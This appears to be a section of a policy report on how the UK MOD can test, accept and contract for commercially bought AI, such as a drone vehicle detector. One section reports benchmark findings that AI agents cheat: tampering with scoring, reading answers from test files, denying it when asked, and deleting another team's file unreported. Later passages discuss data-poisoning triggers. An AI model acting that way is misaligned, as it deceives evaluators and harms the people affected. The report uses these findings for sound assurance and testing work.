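Fully testing every product on the market would be far too slow, so the MOD needs a way to choose which ones to test fully. Its answer is the AI Model Arena, a shared testing platform similar to the one Phil Morris of Palantir proposed to Parliament in 2024. The idea grew out of the Royal Navy's work with Advai, a British AI company, and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that works on public sector data problems. In that work, the MOD independently tested models from several suppliers side by side for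 the first time.

The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, an announcement from November 2025, describes a pilot developed with Advai and a government investment fund for national security technology. The platform is supposed to assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Its assessments are based on defence requirements, including JSP 936, and suppliers receive feedback so that they can improve their models.

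The announcement does not define the four categories. For the vehicle detector, performance would presumably mean how many vehicles it finds in normal conditions, and reliability would mean whether it does so consistently. Robustness would mean how well it works in smoke or with poor images, and security would mean how well it withstands deliberate attacks.

The Defence AI Centre says the Arena will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. The same announcement leaves more comprehensive testing to the stages before deployment, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The more limited role is more believable, and Government Transformation's *MoD launches AI Model Arena to speed up defence procurement* also calls the platform an early-stage filter.

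Testing 100 models at once also makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. Suppose every model really finds 88 percent of vehicles, so that none meets the 90 percent requirement. In a test with 500 vehicles, about nine of the models would still be expected to score 90 percent or more by chance. The MOD should therefore test the leading models again on new footage before relying on their scores. Feedback creates a similar problem, because a supplier that submits repeated versions can gradually fit its model to the test. A final set of images on which no supplier has received feedback would help with both problems.

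The Arena was running competitions by September 2026. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a notice published on 3 September, invited suppliers to enter one for software that detects military objects from autonomous drones operating over land in a swarm. The sponsor is the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the government set up to help front-line forces adopt AI faster.

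| Stage | Planned dates | What suppliers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 September to 11 October 2026 | Demonstrate their models on a military object detection task |
| 2 | 14 to 30 October 2026, followed by evaluation | Work with military users and increasingly representative data |
| 3 | Early 2027 | Develop models rapidly and show that they are suitable for continued joint work |

The MOD does not appear to have published any results by early December, so it is too soon to judge whether the Arena picks good products. The design is sensible because suppliers have to demonstrate their models and cannot win on written proposals alone. Stage 2 should also reveal some of the military delta, but it lasts only 17 days, which is little time to find rare failures or to see how a model performs in different seasons.

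Stage 3 could make it harder to distinguish bought-in AI from in-house AI. If a company reworks its detector with the MOD, using MOD data for an MOD purpose, the result starts to look like AI developed "for" the MOD under paragraph 198. The MOD would need the same confidence in it either way, but would have far better records of the new work than of the original model.

Livingstone's *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) reported in September that Ukraine was also giving British companies access to battlefield data for developing AI drones. Up to twelve companies will be able to use more than six million object detections, according to Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms* (2026). There is no sign that the scheme is part of the Arena competition, though it could help suppliers overcome the same weakness,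 a lack of military images.

Many of the six million detections may show the same vehicle or come from the same flight, so they should not be counted as six million independent trials. It would make sense for the MOD to keep some of the flights back for testing.

A model that does well in the Arena would still need testing against specialist attackers, on the actual drone and with the people who will use it. The MOD would also still need the supplier's provenance records and enough trials to support any claim about rare errors.

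### How widely products differ

Some differences between products appear only when someone tests them all the same way. Gray Swan tested 20 models as AI agents on the same 25 scenarios of ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which each one cheated. It published the figures in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that cheating included tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

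| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Three of these models come from Google, and their rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. A buyer therefore cannot judge a model by who made it, and a contractor that switches to a cheaper model from the same company may deliver a very different product.

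Small differences in the table may not mean much. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, also scored 4.1 percent, but Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between 4.1 and 62.8 percent is far too large for such uncertainty to explain. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. So a low cheating rate would not make a model safe to use on documents captured from an enemy.

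Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, and the lowest cheating rate was zero. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Gray Swan's figures are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often one would cheat in a British headquarters.

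Cheating also makes agents look more capable than they are. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models tested on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from the test system's own files. The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more after warnings.

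NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that such loopholes can mean a test does not measure what its designers think it does, and that they put models that follow the instructions at a disadvantage. The traffic company's detector is unlikely to cause this problem, because it only labels pictures and has no access to the scoring system. An agent that plans supply runs or writes software might have that access, so the Arena's staff would need to examine how it reached its answers as well as how many it got right.

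Testers cannot rely entirely on human inspectors or other AI models to spot an agent cheating on a test, since both can be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts whose use a computer can detect automatically. For a supply-planning agent, testers could leave an answer file within the agent's reach and log whether the agent opens it.

Outsiders should run such tests, but they may have interests of their own. Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations but also sells private ones to AI developers. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science. Even a fully independent tester can miss hidden faults, or fail to notice that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If such a problem appears later, a team that trained its own model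 can search the training records for the cause, while a buyer may have to ask the supplier to look.

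## Accepting a product whose development record is incomplete

Suppose the vehicle detector does well in the Army's tests, but the traffic company will not say where it got its training photographs. Army programmers would know this about a detector they had built themselves. This is an evidence shortfall, which means that the buyer of an outside product lacks evidence an in-house project would have. Paragraph 198 of JSP 936 mentions extra assurance capability for such cases, but the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) does not explain what this capability should do or how to tell whether it has done enough. Where MOD staff lack the skills, paragraph 186 requires outside support that also builds the ministry's own competence.

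Nuclear plants and aircraft makers have had the same problem for decades, because they use ordinary commercial products where a failure could kill people. Their rules differ on how far checks on a finished product can make up for a missing development record.

### Commercial parts in American nuclear plants

American nuclear plants normally buy the parts they need for safety, such as those that shut down the reactor, from manufacturers that follow a special nuclear quality programme. The alternative is commercial-grade dedication, which means checking an ordinary part thoroughly enough to use it for the same job. A part that passes is "deemed equivalent" to one made under the nuclear programme, according to *§ 21.3 Definitions* in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, as of July 2026.

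The equivalence covers only reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function. Nobody has to show that the manufacturer followed nuclear procedures. This is close to the idea in paragraph 198, and the American definition is just as vague about how much assurance is enough.

For a relay that starts an emergency cooling pump, for example, the buyer first identifies the critical characteristics, which are the features that will give reasonable assurance once verified. These might include the voltage at which the relay closes, how quickly it closes, and whether it still works during an earthquake, but not the colour of its casing. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, tells its inspectors that not every design requirement has to be a critical characteristic. For each critical characteristic, the buyer must choose a verification method and a pass mark that suits the plant.

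The buyer does most of the checking after delivery, through special tests and inspections, such as closing the relay 500 times on a shaking table. If that is not enough, the regulation allows three additions. The buyer can survey the supplier by visiting the factory to see whether it controls what matters, such as the quality of the springs. It can verify at the source by having an inspector watch a production step that the factory may not go past without them. It can also analyse records of how the part has performed in earlier use.

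Testing also works for machine learning, and in one respect it works better than it does for relays. Two relays from the same box can differ, so the one a buyer tests may not represent the others. Every copy of one version of the detector is identical, and the Army can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the copy on the drone matches the one it tested.

Methods that involve visiting the supplier are less useful here. A survey could show how the traffic company checks its labels today, but not how it checked them when it trained the current detector. An inspector could watch the company train its next model, but that would help only if the Army were willing to wait for that model.

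The larger difference is in what the buyer is trying to verify. An engineer can list a relay's critical characteristics on one page and measure each of them, but there is no complete specification of what a detector has learned. The Army can write "finds vehicles under netting", but any test will sample only a few of the endless patterns of netting. The NRC's *Part 21 Rulemaking* describes new industry guidance for cases where design information is incomplete, which suggests starting with each way the part could fail and what would follow. The Army could do this with its own list of hazards and would soon identify the mislabelled ambulance, but not a failure that nobody had imagined. The guidance also requires a completed and accepted design before dedication begins, so a detector that kept learning in service would not qualify.

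The regulation also excludes a power plant part from the commercial-grade category if finding its defects requires inspections during design and manufacture, because the buyer could not verify one or more critical characteristics afterwards. Freedom from tampering looks like such a characteristic. If an enemy slipped false labels in among the training photographs, the best time to find them was before training. By the American logic, the Army could not dedicate the traffic company's detector for any job in which such tampering would be dangerous.

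The manufacturer, plant operator or specialist firm that dedicates a part must keep auditable records and report defects. This would be a reasonable model for the MOD's extra assurance capability, because it makes a named organisation responsible for making up the shortfall.

### Smart instruments in British nuclear plants

British nuclear plants face a problem closer to the Army's when they buy smart instruments, such as a pressure sensor with a microprocessor inside. The manufacturer wrote the software for industry in general, and much of the evidence about it is in confidential company files. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out what it expects in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors that is due for a major review in December 2026.

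ONR wants two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" covers how the manufacturer specified, built and tested the instrument. "Independent confidence building" is a thorough examination of the finished product by people who do not work for the supplier, preferably using different methods. More of one may reduce the need for the other, but both have to be sound. Like the MOD's munitions code, a common position that ONR publishes with other nuclear regulators says that testing the end product is not enough. This is stricter than American dedication, which relies mostly on checks after delivery. Guerra et al., who describe how to justify a smart instrument for the highest British safety class, note that significant differences remain between the UK and other countries.

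Manufacturers of general industrial products rarely have a perfect development record, so the guide has a procedure for gaps. Other evidence can cover a small gap. For example, if the manufacturer has no formal staff development programme, a review of staff CVs and qualifications may be enough. A larger gap needs compensating activities aimed at the particular weakness. Bowell's *UK licensing challenges* gives two examples: extra tests on individual software modules by the manufacturer, and statistical tests by either the manufacturer or the buyer. The manufacturer may also improve its design documents afterwards, provided that it did the work they describe.

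A serious gap does not have to end a purchase. When ONR assessed one proposed reactor design, the company behind it had already found that the production of a control platform called FirmSys fell significantly short of what the highest safety class required. ONR judged the company's programme of work to address the shortfalls suitable, so the assessment could continue, although the work still had to be done.

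The MOD would do well to copy ONR's rule against counting the same work twice. A team that uses one technique both to fill a gap and as an independent check must make the two uses suitably different, for example by analysing the code with a second tool. The Army planned to test any detector, even one written by its own programmers, on 2,995 encounters with protected vehicles. That test therefore cannot also make up for the traffic company's missing records, so the Army has to do something extra.

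Parkes (2022) explains in *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK* that ONR, the nuclear regulator, expects a plant's assessors to see the supplier's evidence even when it is commercially confidential, often under a non-disclosure agreement. A certificate from an independent test house may help for less critical instruments, but the plant still has to judge whether it applies to its own use.

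If the manufacturer will not release its source code, ONR's response depends on the instrument's safety class. In the lowest class, ONR may accept the instrument with a wider range of tests. In the middle class, statistical testing may be appropriate once every reasonable attempt to get the code has failed. The guide offers no such alternative for the highest class.

ONR also limits the reliability a plant can claim without good evidence. Unless the plant can robustly justify a better figure, it should assume that a computer-based safety system will fail about three of every ten times it is needed. The best figure ONR considers justifiable for a single system is one failure in 10,000, and demonstrating that by testing alone, with 99 percent confidence, would take about 46,000 tests without a failure. An Army risk owner who adopted the default would have to assume an unproven detector mislabels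 three ambulances in ten. Analysts who caught nine in ten of those mistakes would still miss errors on 3 ambulances in 100, which is 30 times the limit the Army set for the detector alone.

It is unclear how much of this approach suits machine learning. Examiners of a pressure sensor can read its code and find a faulty calculation, but they could learn almost nothing from the detector's code about how it handles ambulances. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), research that ONR commissioned from a safety consultancy, points out that even "failure" is hard to define for a system that learned its behaviour from data. It suggests considering more detailed claims, arguments and evidence in place of the two-part approach, which would bring nuclear practice closer to the assurance case the Army already uses. How to weigh a supplier's evidence against independent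 assessment is unsettled for ordinary software too, and Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition* mentions continuing research on the question.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the trial most relevant to the MOD. Over seven months, regulators and companies, including the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator and Rolls-Royce Submarines, discussed two proposed uses of machine learning to interpret images. They found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. A person can often check the output of such systems, for instance by looking at an X-ray on which the software has marked a defect. However, ONR reported that research had not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, although AI could work in many applications alongside other technology. The project examined concepts rather than working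 systems, so it offers only mild support for using a detector that an analyst supervises, and it offers no support for using one that directs artillery.

### Service history in aviation

Aviation has rules for using a product's past performance as evidence. Under DO-178C, the 2011 standard that American and European regulators accept for software on civil aircraft, developers mainly have to show that they followed a disciplined process. A company that wants to reuse software without a full development record can seek some credit for the software's service history if that history demonstrates equivalent safety. The credit depends on how carefully the company controlled versions and collected problem reports, how closely the earlier use resembles the new one, how long the software ran, and how many errors occurred.

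The first Ariane 5 launch, in 1996, shows why the resemblance between a product's earlier use and its new one matters. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because of navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a number grew too large for the space the software allotted to it.

Even a failure-free operating record in the right conditions may be too short to show that a product is safe enough. For the most dangerous failures of an airliner's systems, the usual target is about one failure per billion flight hours. Showing from operating history alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a system meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

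A machine learning model's service history can make it look more accurate than it is, even if the model has processed millions of images, because customers may not report every mistake. Suppose the traffic company tells the Army that customers have run 100,000 pictures of ambulances through the current version without reporting one mislabelled as military. If customers reported every mistake, this would put the error rate below about 3 in 100,000, far better than the Army requires. But if they report only one mistake in 50, because traffic planners have no reason to care what kind of vehicle is in the picture, the record shows only that the rate is below about 1.5 in 1,000. That isn't enough to establish that the model meets the Army's limit of 1 in 1,000. The pictures are also of civilian roads, so the error rate over a battlefield could be much higher.

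The Army should turn the aviation conditions into questions for the supplier, asking which version of the product produced the record, who would have noticed an error, and how they would have reported it. The company may be able to answer these questions very well for car counts but not at all for anything else.

### The MOD buyer's choices

JSP 936 allows the Army to respond to a gap by testing the product more, restricting where or how people use it, adding human checks or technical limits, tailoring the requirements, or refusing the product.

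Restrictions have official backing, since paragraph 75 requires measures that keep a system's behaviour within bounds so that its risks are easier to quantify. Limits on place and time are obvious for a drone, but a limit on function may be the most useful. The Army could switch off the labels that distinguish military from civilian vehicles, so that the detector only draws a box round anything with wheels or tracks. The detector could then no longer mislabel an ambulance as military. But an analyst would have to identify every vehicle, which would take longer. Adelard warns that restrictions can become so strict that AI loses its advantage over conventional equipment.

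Buyers should be more cautious about relying on human checks. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, paragraph 180 recommends that a relevant expert check its output. Adelard observes that some wrong outputs look plausible, so a buyer cannot assume that an operator will step in. An analyst who looks only at what the detector has marked will never see a truck that it missed. The Army could reduce this problem by having analysts watch a random tenth of the video with the detector's marks removed. If the detector missed vehicles in 20 clips, the sample would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. The Army might still learn of the problem only after a convoy had driven past the hidden vehicles.

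A technical guard is separate software that checks or blocks the detector's output. Suppose the detector mislabels 1 ambulance in 500, and a guard that looks for medical markings catches 80 percent of mislabelled ambulances in a general test. If the guard did equally well on the detector's real mistakes, only 1 ambulance in 2,500 would get through. But the detector may make most of its mistakes when mud covers the markings, which is also when the guard is weakest. If the guard catches only 30 percent of the real mistakes, about 1 ambulance in 714 gets through, which exceeds the limit. To address this danger, ONR expects plants that need different safety systems for their most important functions to have at least one that does not use a computer.

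Unlike the other options, tailoring adds no evidence about the detector. Paragraph 17 states that the nature of AI may make it impossible to comply with some requirements in some applications, and calls for "a demonstrably responsible approach". Paragraph 18 then requires the team to assess the risk and manage any that the tailoring adds. Since paragraph 202 makes provenance records compulsory, a team that wants the detector without them has to tailor that requirement, even if it also takes other measures.

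Paragraph 17 fits this case awkwardly because the traffic company has chosen not to disclose its sources, and nothing in the nature of AI prevents it from doing so. Paragraph 64 makes more allowance for secrecy. It tells teams to take intellectual property into account and recommends "alternative strategies" where there are well-founded reasons not to provide full visibility. But it concerns how well people understand a system, and the separate duty on provenance still applies. The Army therefore has good grounds to press for confidential access before it considers tailoring.

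Paragraph 87 requires senior leaders to keep evidence of their decisions about ethical risk. A useful record for the detector would state which requirement the team could not meet, what it was for, what the team did instead, and what doubt remained. An entry such as "Training data unavailable; risk accepted" would be nearly worthless, because a later reader could not tell whether anyone had thought about tampering.

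Under paragraph 206, the MOD must not adopt AI if there is too much "assurance risk", the risk that comes from weaknesses in the assurance process itself. The paragraph sets no threshold. The rule applies however good the product might be, so the MOD could have to refuse a detector that works perfectly if nobody has adequate grounds to trust it.

### A detector with undisclosed training data

The Army should first ask the traffic company to show its records to an independent auditor under a non-disclosure agreement. If the company refuses even this, the Army has to consider separately each purpose the records would have served.

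| Purpose of the records | Best available substitute | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| To show that the data suited the job | Extra tests on new Army footage, especially in conditions the company may have neglected | Small for common failures, larger for rare ones |
| To rule out tampering | Attacks by specialists, and comparison with a detector trained on other data | Considerable, because a hidden trigger may escape every test |
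| To show that the data were lawful and ethical | The company's written assurance | Almost as large as before |

The Army can make up for most of the missing evidence about suitability by running its own tests. An in-house team would check whether its training data included enough snow. The Army can instead fly the traffic company's detector over snow and count what it misses. It should do more of this testing than it would for an in-house product, because it does not know where the detector is likely to be weak.

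The Army can also narrow the operating domain. Dropping winter and netting would cut the specification's 24 combinations of conditions to nine, covering three seasons and three kinds of terrain. The Army could test those nine more thoroughly for the same money, but the detector would be no use in winter or against an enemy competent enough to use netting.

Neither measure protects much against tampering. A planted trigger, such as a roof pattern that makes the detector ignore a vehicle, would work equally well on open farmland in June and in a snowy wood. The pattern might never appear in 2,995 ordinary encounters, and an enemy could paint it on every truck on the day of an attack.

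A second detector offers better protection. If another company trained it on different photographs, the same trigger is unlikely to work on both. The system could alert the analyst whenever one detector found a vehicle and the other did not. The second detector could be much simpler than the first. Adelard gives the example of a decision tree or a set of rules that checks whether a complex neural network's decisions are safe. The Army would have to make sure that the two companies had not bought their photographs from the same mapping firm, which is difficult when one of them will not name its sources.

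The company's written promise that its data is lawful would let the Army blame the company, and perhaps sue it, if the promise proved false, but it is not evidence that the data is lawful. A risk owner can accept uncertainty about how well a detector works, but accepting a risk does not make unlawful data lawful, so the Army would need legal advice before it tailored this part of the requirement.

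### Equal confidence or accepted risk

Compensating work can narrow the gap without closing it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose MOD specialists think there is a 2 percent chance that somebody tampered with the traffic company's data, compared with 0.1 percent for data that Army programmers had collected and guarded. The specialists attack the company's detector with methods that would expose half of all planted triggers, and find nothing. The chance of tampering falls to about 1 percent, still ten times the figure for the in-house detector. To reach 0.1 percent, their methods would have to expose about 95 percent of triggers, and it is doubtful that anyone could show they did.

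The Army could therefore spend a great deal on testing and still be less sure of the purchased detector than of its own. A risk owner who then approves it for the original job accepts a greater risk. This may be the right decision in a war, but it should not be recorded in the file as equivalent assurance. The extra risk also counts towards the ethical risk rating, so somebody more senior may have to make the decision.

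Alternatively, the Army can change what it needs to be confident about. With the military labels switched off and a second detector running, the claim that nobody tampered with the first detector matters much less. The Army now has to show that an enemy who fooled the first detector would not endanger a convoy by doing so. It can test this by deliberately feeding the system false results and seeing whether the second detector and the analysts notice. If the evidence for that claim is as good as the evidence an in-house team would have had for its own detector, the risk owner can be equally confident in the whole system while remaining less confident in the first detector. Paragraph 207 supports this reasoning by recommending that AI be judged within the system it operates in.

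Such an argument works only while the safeguards stay in place. If a busy unit turned off the second detector because it raised too many alarms, there would no longer be a case for equal confidence, even though the product had not changed.

The answer also depends on how the Army would use the detector. It could reasonably use the undisclosed detector to count vehicles on its own training grounds, where a wrong count would only waste a few hours. For reconnaissance, it might accept the limited version if its lawyers were satisfied about the data. If a commander wanted the detector's labels to go straight to the guns, with seconds to decide and no analyst watching, none of the substitutes would be good enough, and paragraph 206 would require the Army to refuse.

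## Updates, contract rights and control after purchase

A risk owner accepts one version of the vehicle detector, on one kind of drone, against an enemy with known habits. All of these can change within weeks. The traffic company may retrain its model, the Army may fit a new camera, and enemy units may start using a different kind of netting. As these changes add up, the original test results become a less reliable guide to how the detector performs for the analysts who use it.

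Under the draft terms in *Contract Purchase Agreement PA0000003751* (2026), from Dstl, the MOD's science laboratory, the MOD counts as having accepted goods a reasonable time after it takes ownership, unless it has rejected them. On such terms the Army accepts the detector once, but the risk owner has to keep deciding whether the risk is still acceptable. The Army could therefore lose confidence in a detector that it can no longer send back.

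Cloud services can change with the least warning. If the detector is a file on the drone, the Army can detect any alteration by checking the file's digital fingerprint. If the drone instead sends its video to the company's computers, the company can replace the model overnight, and the Army will see only the answers. The Army could submit the same 200 clips every morning and compare the results with the previous day's. If a new version gave different answers for 2 percent of clips, this check would have a 98 percent chance of catching the change on the first morning. The check would work less well for a language model, which may word the same answer differently each time.

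### Monitoring and retesting

Paragraphs 172 to 181 of JSP 936 require MOD teams to monitor the system and its environment, and to retest the AI's existing abilities after every update (regression testing). If the AI stays the same but the system that hosts it changes substantially, for example through a new processor, the team must demonstrate that performance is still satisfactory.

Paragraph 181 requires procedures for continued assurance where AI "is intended for modification". However, a supplier may alter a product even if the Army has no such intention. Paragraph 172 covers most of this gap because it applies to any update, whoever makes it. But the Army can test only the updates it knows about.

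The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor at an appropriate rate but does not specify one. Suppose analysts check 50 vehicles a week in video without the detector's marks. A detector that finds 92 percent of vehicles will miss about four. If the Army investigates whenever the detector misses nine or more in a week, it will have a false alarm slightly less than once a year on average. If detection falls to 80 percent, the Army has a 69 percent chance of noticing in the first week and 91 percent within two.

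Rare errors take longer to notice. If the share of ambulances that the detector labels as military rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the Army would see one such error a week instead of one every five weeks. The Army might need a month to be reasonably sure that the increase was not due to chance.

An in-house detector would have the same delay, but Army programmers could then start retraining their own model that afternoon, while the buyer of a finished product has to ask the supplier to do it.

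### Routine updates and material changes

Repeating every test after every update would be safest, but it could be too slow. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by experts from ministries, industry and universities, gives the example of an enemy that covers its anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. The AI on a fighter aircraft may then miss them, so the air force wants to retrain it before the next mission. The agency warns that repeating the whole initial cycle "could be incompatible with operational time constraints". It wants the authorities that certify military systems to help develop a faster method that explicitly weighs safety against the aims of the mission. It suggests testing each new model in a controlled environment and then introducing it gradually into live missions.

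CSIS proposes a version of this for MOD contracts. Routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data within the same operating domain, would go through an accelerated process. Material changes, such as a new model architecture, a new operating domain or a change in the risk profile, would get a full assessment. The Defence AI Centre would publish the criteria for telling the two apart.

Suppose the Army uses version 4 of the detector, which finds only 60 percent of trucks under a new kind of netting. The company offers version 5, retrained on Army pictures of those trucks. The architecture is the same and the specification already mentions netting, so the update looks routine. The table compares how the Army might handle the update under each process. The times are invented.

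| Step | As a routine update | As a material change |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Confirm that the architecture, use and operating domain are the same | Repeat the hazard analysis and the ethical risk assessment |
| New behaviour | Film 300 encounters with trucks under the new netting | Film the same 300, plus new footage in all 24 combinations of conditions |
| Old behaviour | Replay the footage that the Army used to test version 4 | Film 2,995 new encounters with protected vehicles |
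| Introduction | Run version 5 for two days without showing analysts its labels | Try it with one unit before the others |
| Approval | The person whom the contract names for routine updates | Whoever the new risk rating requires |
| Time | About a week | At least 15 weeks |

Version 5 would pass the netting test if it missed no more than 21 of the 300 trucks. The replay saves the most time. If each of the 2,995 recorded encounters with a protected vehicle lasts a minute, the footage runs for about 50 hours, and ten computers could process it in about five hours. But the replay is good evidence only if the company has never seen the footage, including the clips that version 4 got wrong.

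Now suppose the replay shows version 5 labelling three ambulances as military, all of them partly hidden by trees. The model may have learned from the new pictures that half-hidden vehicles usually belong to an army. Version 5 fails because the test allows no such errors. The update has changed the risk profile, which makes it a material change, although nobody could have known this from the company's description. Every update therefore needs the regression test before the Army can decide which process applies. In the meantime, the Army could keep version 4 and have analysts watch the video unaided wherever the enemy uses the new netting.

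CSIS's distinction may also delay the most urgent updates. These respond to something new that the enemy has done, which may take the system outside its operating domain. If the Army's specification had not mentioned netting, version 5 would have been a material change from the start. The Army can avoid some of these delays by defining the domain broadly, but it then has to do more testing before it accepts the product.

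Even a week would be too long for the fighter aircraft. In one night, the Army might manage to film 29 trucks under the new netting, the minimum for showing a detection rate above 90 percent, and then only if the detector finds them all. A detector with a true detection rate of 95 percent would do so less than a quarter of the time. An overnight update will therefore usually mean accepting less confidence. This may still be the right choice, since a pilot flying towards hidden missiles could be safer with a hastily tested model than with one known to miss them. The risk owner should record the lower confidence as an accepted risk, whoever built the model.

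Without such urgency, the Army does not need to take every update. If the company released one every fortnight and each took a week to check, the testers would spend half the year on this one product. The UK Ministry of Defence also warns in JSP 936 that continuous release can lower design quality, because developers are already writing the next version while they test the last.

CSIS wants contracts to specify who decides whether to retrain a model and what prompts that decision, such as falling performance or incident reports from operators. It also wants the MOD to set aside money for monitoring and retraining from the start. Both proposals are sensible, but CSIS would give routine retraining decisions to the RAISO, whom the MOD does not expect to act as a tester or certifier. The detector's risk owner would be a better choice, because that person already has to judge the evidence.

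### The rights a buyer needs

An in-house team can keep an old version of its model or retrain it without asking anyone, but the Army needs contractual rights to do either with the traffic company's detector.

| Right | What the Army could do with it |
|---|---|
| Access to training data | Find out why version 5 confuses ambulances with army trucks |
| A copy of the weights | Run, test and retrain the model without the company |
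| Control of the test sets | Compare versions on footage the company has not seen |
| Logs | Trace a wrong label to the picture and version that produced it |
| Notice of change | Test an update before analysts start using it |
| Version freezing | Keep version 4 when version 5 fails |
| Escrow | Recover the data, weights and settings from a neutral party if the company collapses |
| Step-in rights | Take over the service, or appoint somebody else to run it |
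| Disclosure of upstream suppliers | Know whose models and components are in the product, and when they change |
| Freedom from foreign export controls | Repair, modify and move the model without another government's permission |

Paragraph 203 recommends that those drafting contracts consider access to data, algorithms and models throughout a product's life, and specify who owns these and the tests. CSIS describes this as a right of access, but the Army can enforce that right against a company only if the contract includes it.

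Some of these rights are of limited use on their own. A frozen version may stop receiving security fixes, so the Army should also require the company to support each old version for a fixed period. An escrow deposit goes out of date unless the company adds every version that the Army accepts. Somebody should also check that they can rebuild the detector from the deposit. Step-in rights only help if somebody else knows how to run the service, so CSIS wants contracts to name a successor in advance. It also wants suppliers to provide the documents and software tools needed to move a model elsewhere.

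Suppliers have good reasons to resist. According to *Intellectual property in defence contracting*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, commercial technology companies want defence revenue without undermining their existing business or destroying the value of technology they paid to develop. The weights may be the traffic company's most valuable asset, and a small firm might not survive if a competitor got hold of them. Escrow is a reasonable compromise because the Army would get the weights only in agreed circumstances, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or refusal to maintain the product.

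### What the DEFCONs cover

CSIS says that the MOD's existing standard contract conditions (DEFCONs) do not cover training data, model weights, evaluation data or configuration files. This is probably too strong for AI that a contractor develops under an MOD contract. Under *DEFCON 703* (2021), the MOD owns the rights in the results of the work, including software and databases. *DEFCON 705* (2021), for research contracts, defines technical information as including recorded material "whether or not in human readable format", which is a fair description of model weights.

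The gap is much wider for bought-in products. The Ministry of Defence's *The Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) DEFCONs* (2007), guidance that predates the current editions of these contract conditions, explains that the MOD uses DEFCON 703 only for certain kinds of fully funded work. DEFCON 703 gives the MOD no ownership of technology the contractor already had. DEFCON 705 lets the contractor own the results and gives the MOD rights to use them, but the MOD does not normally apply it to product development.

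DEFCON 15, which the MOD can use for products whose development it pays for, comes closest to a step-in right. It lets the MOD have another company modify a design if the original contractor cannot or will not do so on fair terms, or if the product has to connect to someone else's equipment. These conditions suit AI developed "for" the MOD, which paragraph 198 treats as in-house. The traffic company paid for its detector itself, so the Army would get few of these rights unless it negotiated them.

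Retraining can also make it impossible to separate what the Army paid for from what the company already owned. An engineer who adds a bracket to an existing engine can put the bracket on a separate drawing, but retraining can alter weights throughout the network. Before anybody starts work on version 5, the contract should therefore state who owns the retrained weights.

The Army is in a better position with test sets. The Ministry of Defence lists test and evaluation as one of the uses for DEFCON 703, so if the Army hires a firm to film and label ambulances, it should own the results. It should still list the footage and labels as items to deliver, and it would not automatically receive the firm's underlying evaluation methods. DEFCON 705 requires contractors to keep records of their work for five years, but DEFCON 703 has no equivalent requirement. The Army would also have to request logs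 of what the detector did on a particular mission separately, since these are not records of how the contractor did its work.

The Ministry of Defence's (MOD's) standard terms partly cover notice and version freezing. *DNO/522 Nuclear Deterrence Fund* (2025), an MOD contract unrelated to AI, requires both sides to agree in writing to any amendment and the contractor to control all changes to the specification. If the specification requires the detector only to find 90 percent of vehicles, the company can replace the model without changing the specification. Adding the model's version number and digital fingerprint would let the Army require written agreement for every update. The contract has no heading for escrow, step-in rights or retraining, but the MOD could add them as special conditions.

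Dstl's terms require a contractor to report changes in its own ownership and that of its subcontractors, and the MOD may end the contract within six months of such a report. But the terms define a subcontract as one made substantially to carry out the public contract, so an ordinary subscription to a foundation model probably does not qualify. Nor does this duty require a contractor to report a change of model. CSIS's proposed clause would be more useful, because it would require suppliers to disclose their foundation models, other components and the countries where the computers are located, at the start and after any material change.

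The DEFCONs can identify foreign export controls but cannot remove them. On the Ministry of Defence's *Import and Export Control Information*, a form attached to contracts, the parties record whether the MOD needs permission to pass an item to another contractor, as it might if the Army wanted a British firm to retrain an American model. The condition quoted in GlobalSpec's *DEFCON 705*, a catalogue entry, does not require a contractor to break export regulations, so the Army could have a contractual right to the weights and still need US permission before the British firm could access them. Paragraph 204 recommends checking for such restrictions on data and algorithms as well as on models. An Army team that built its own detector on an American model might need the same permission.

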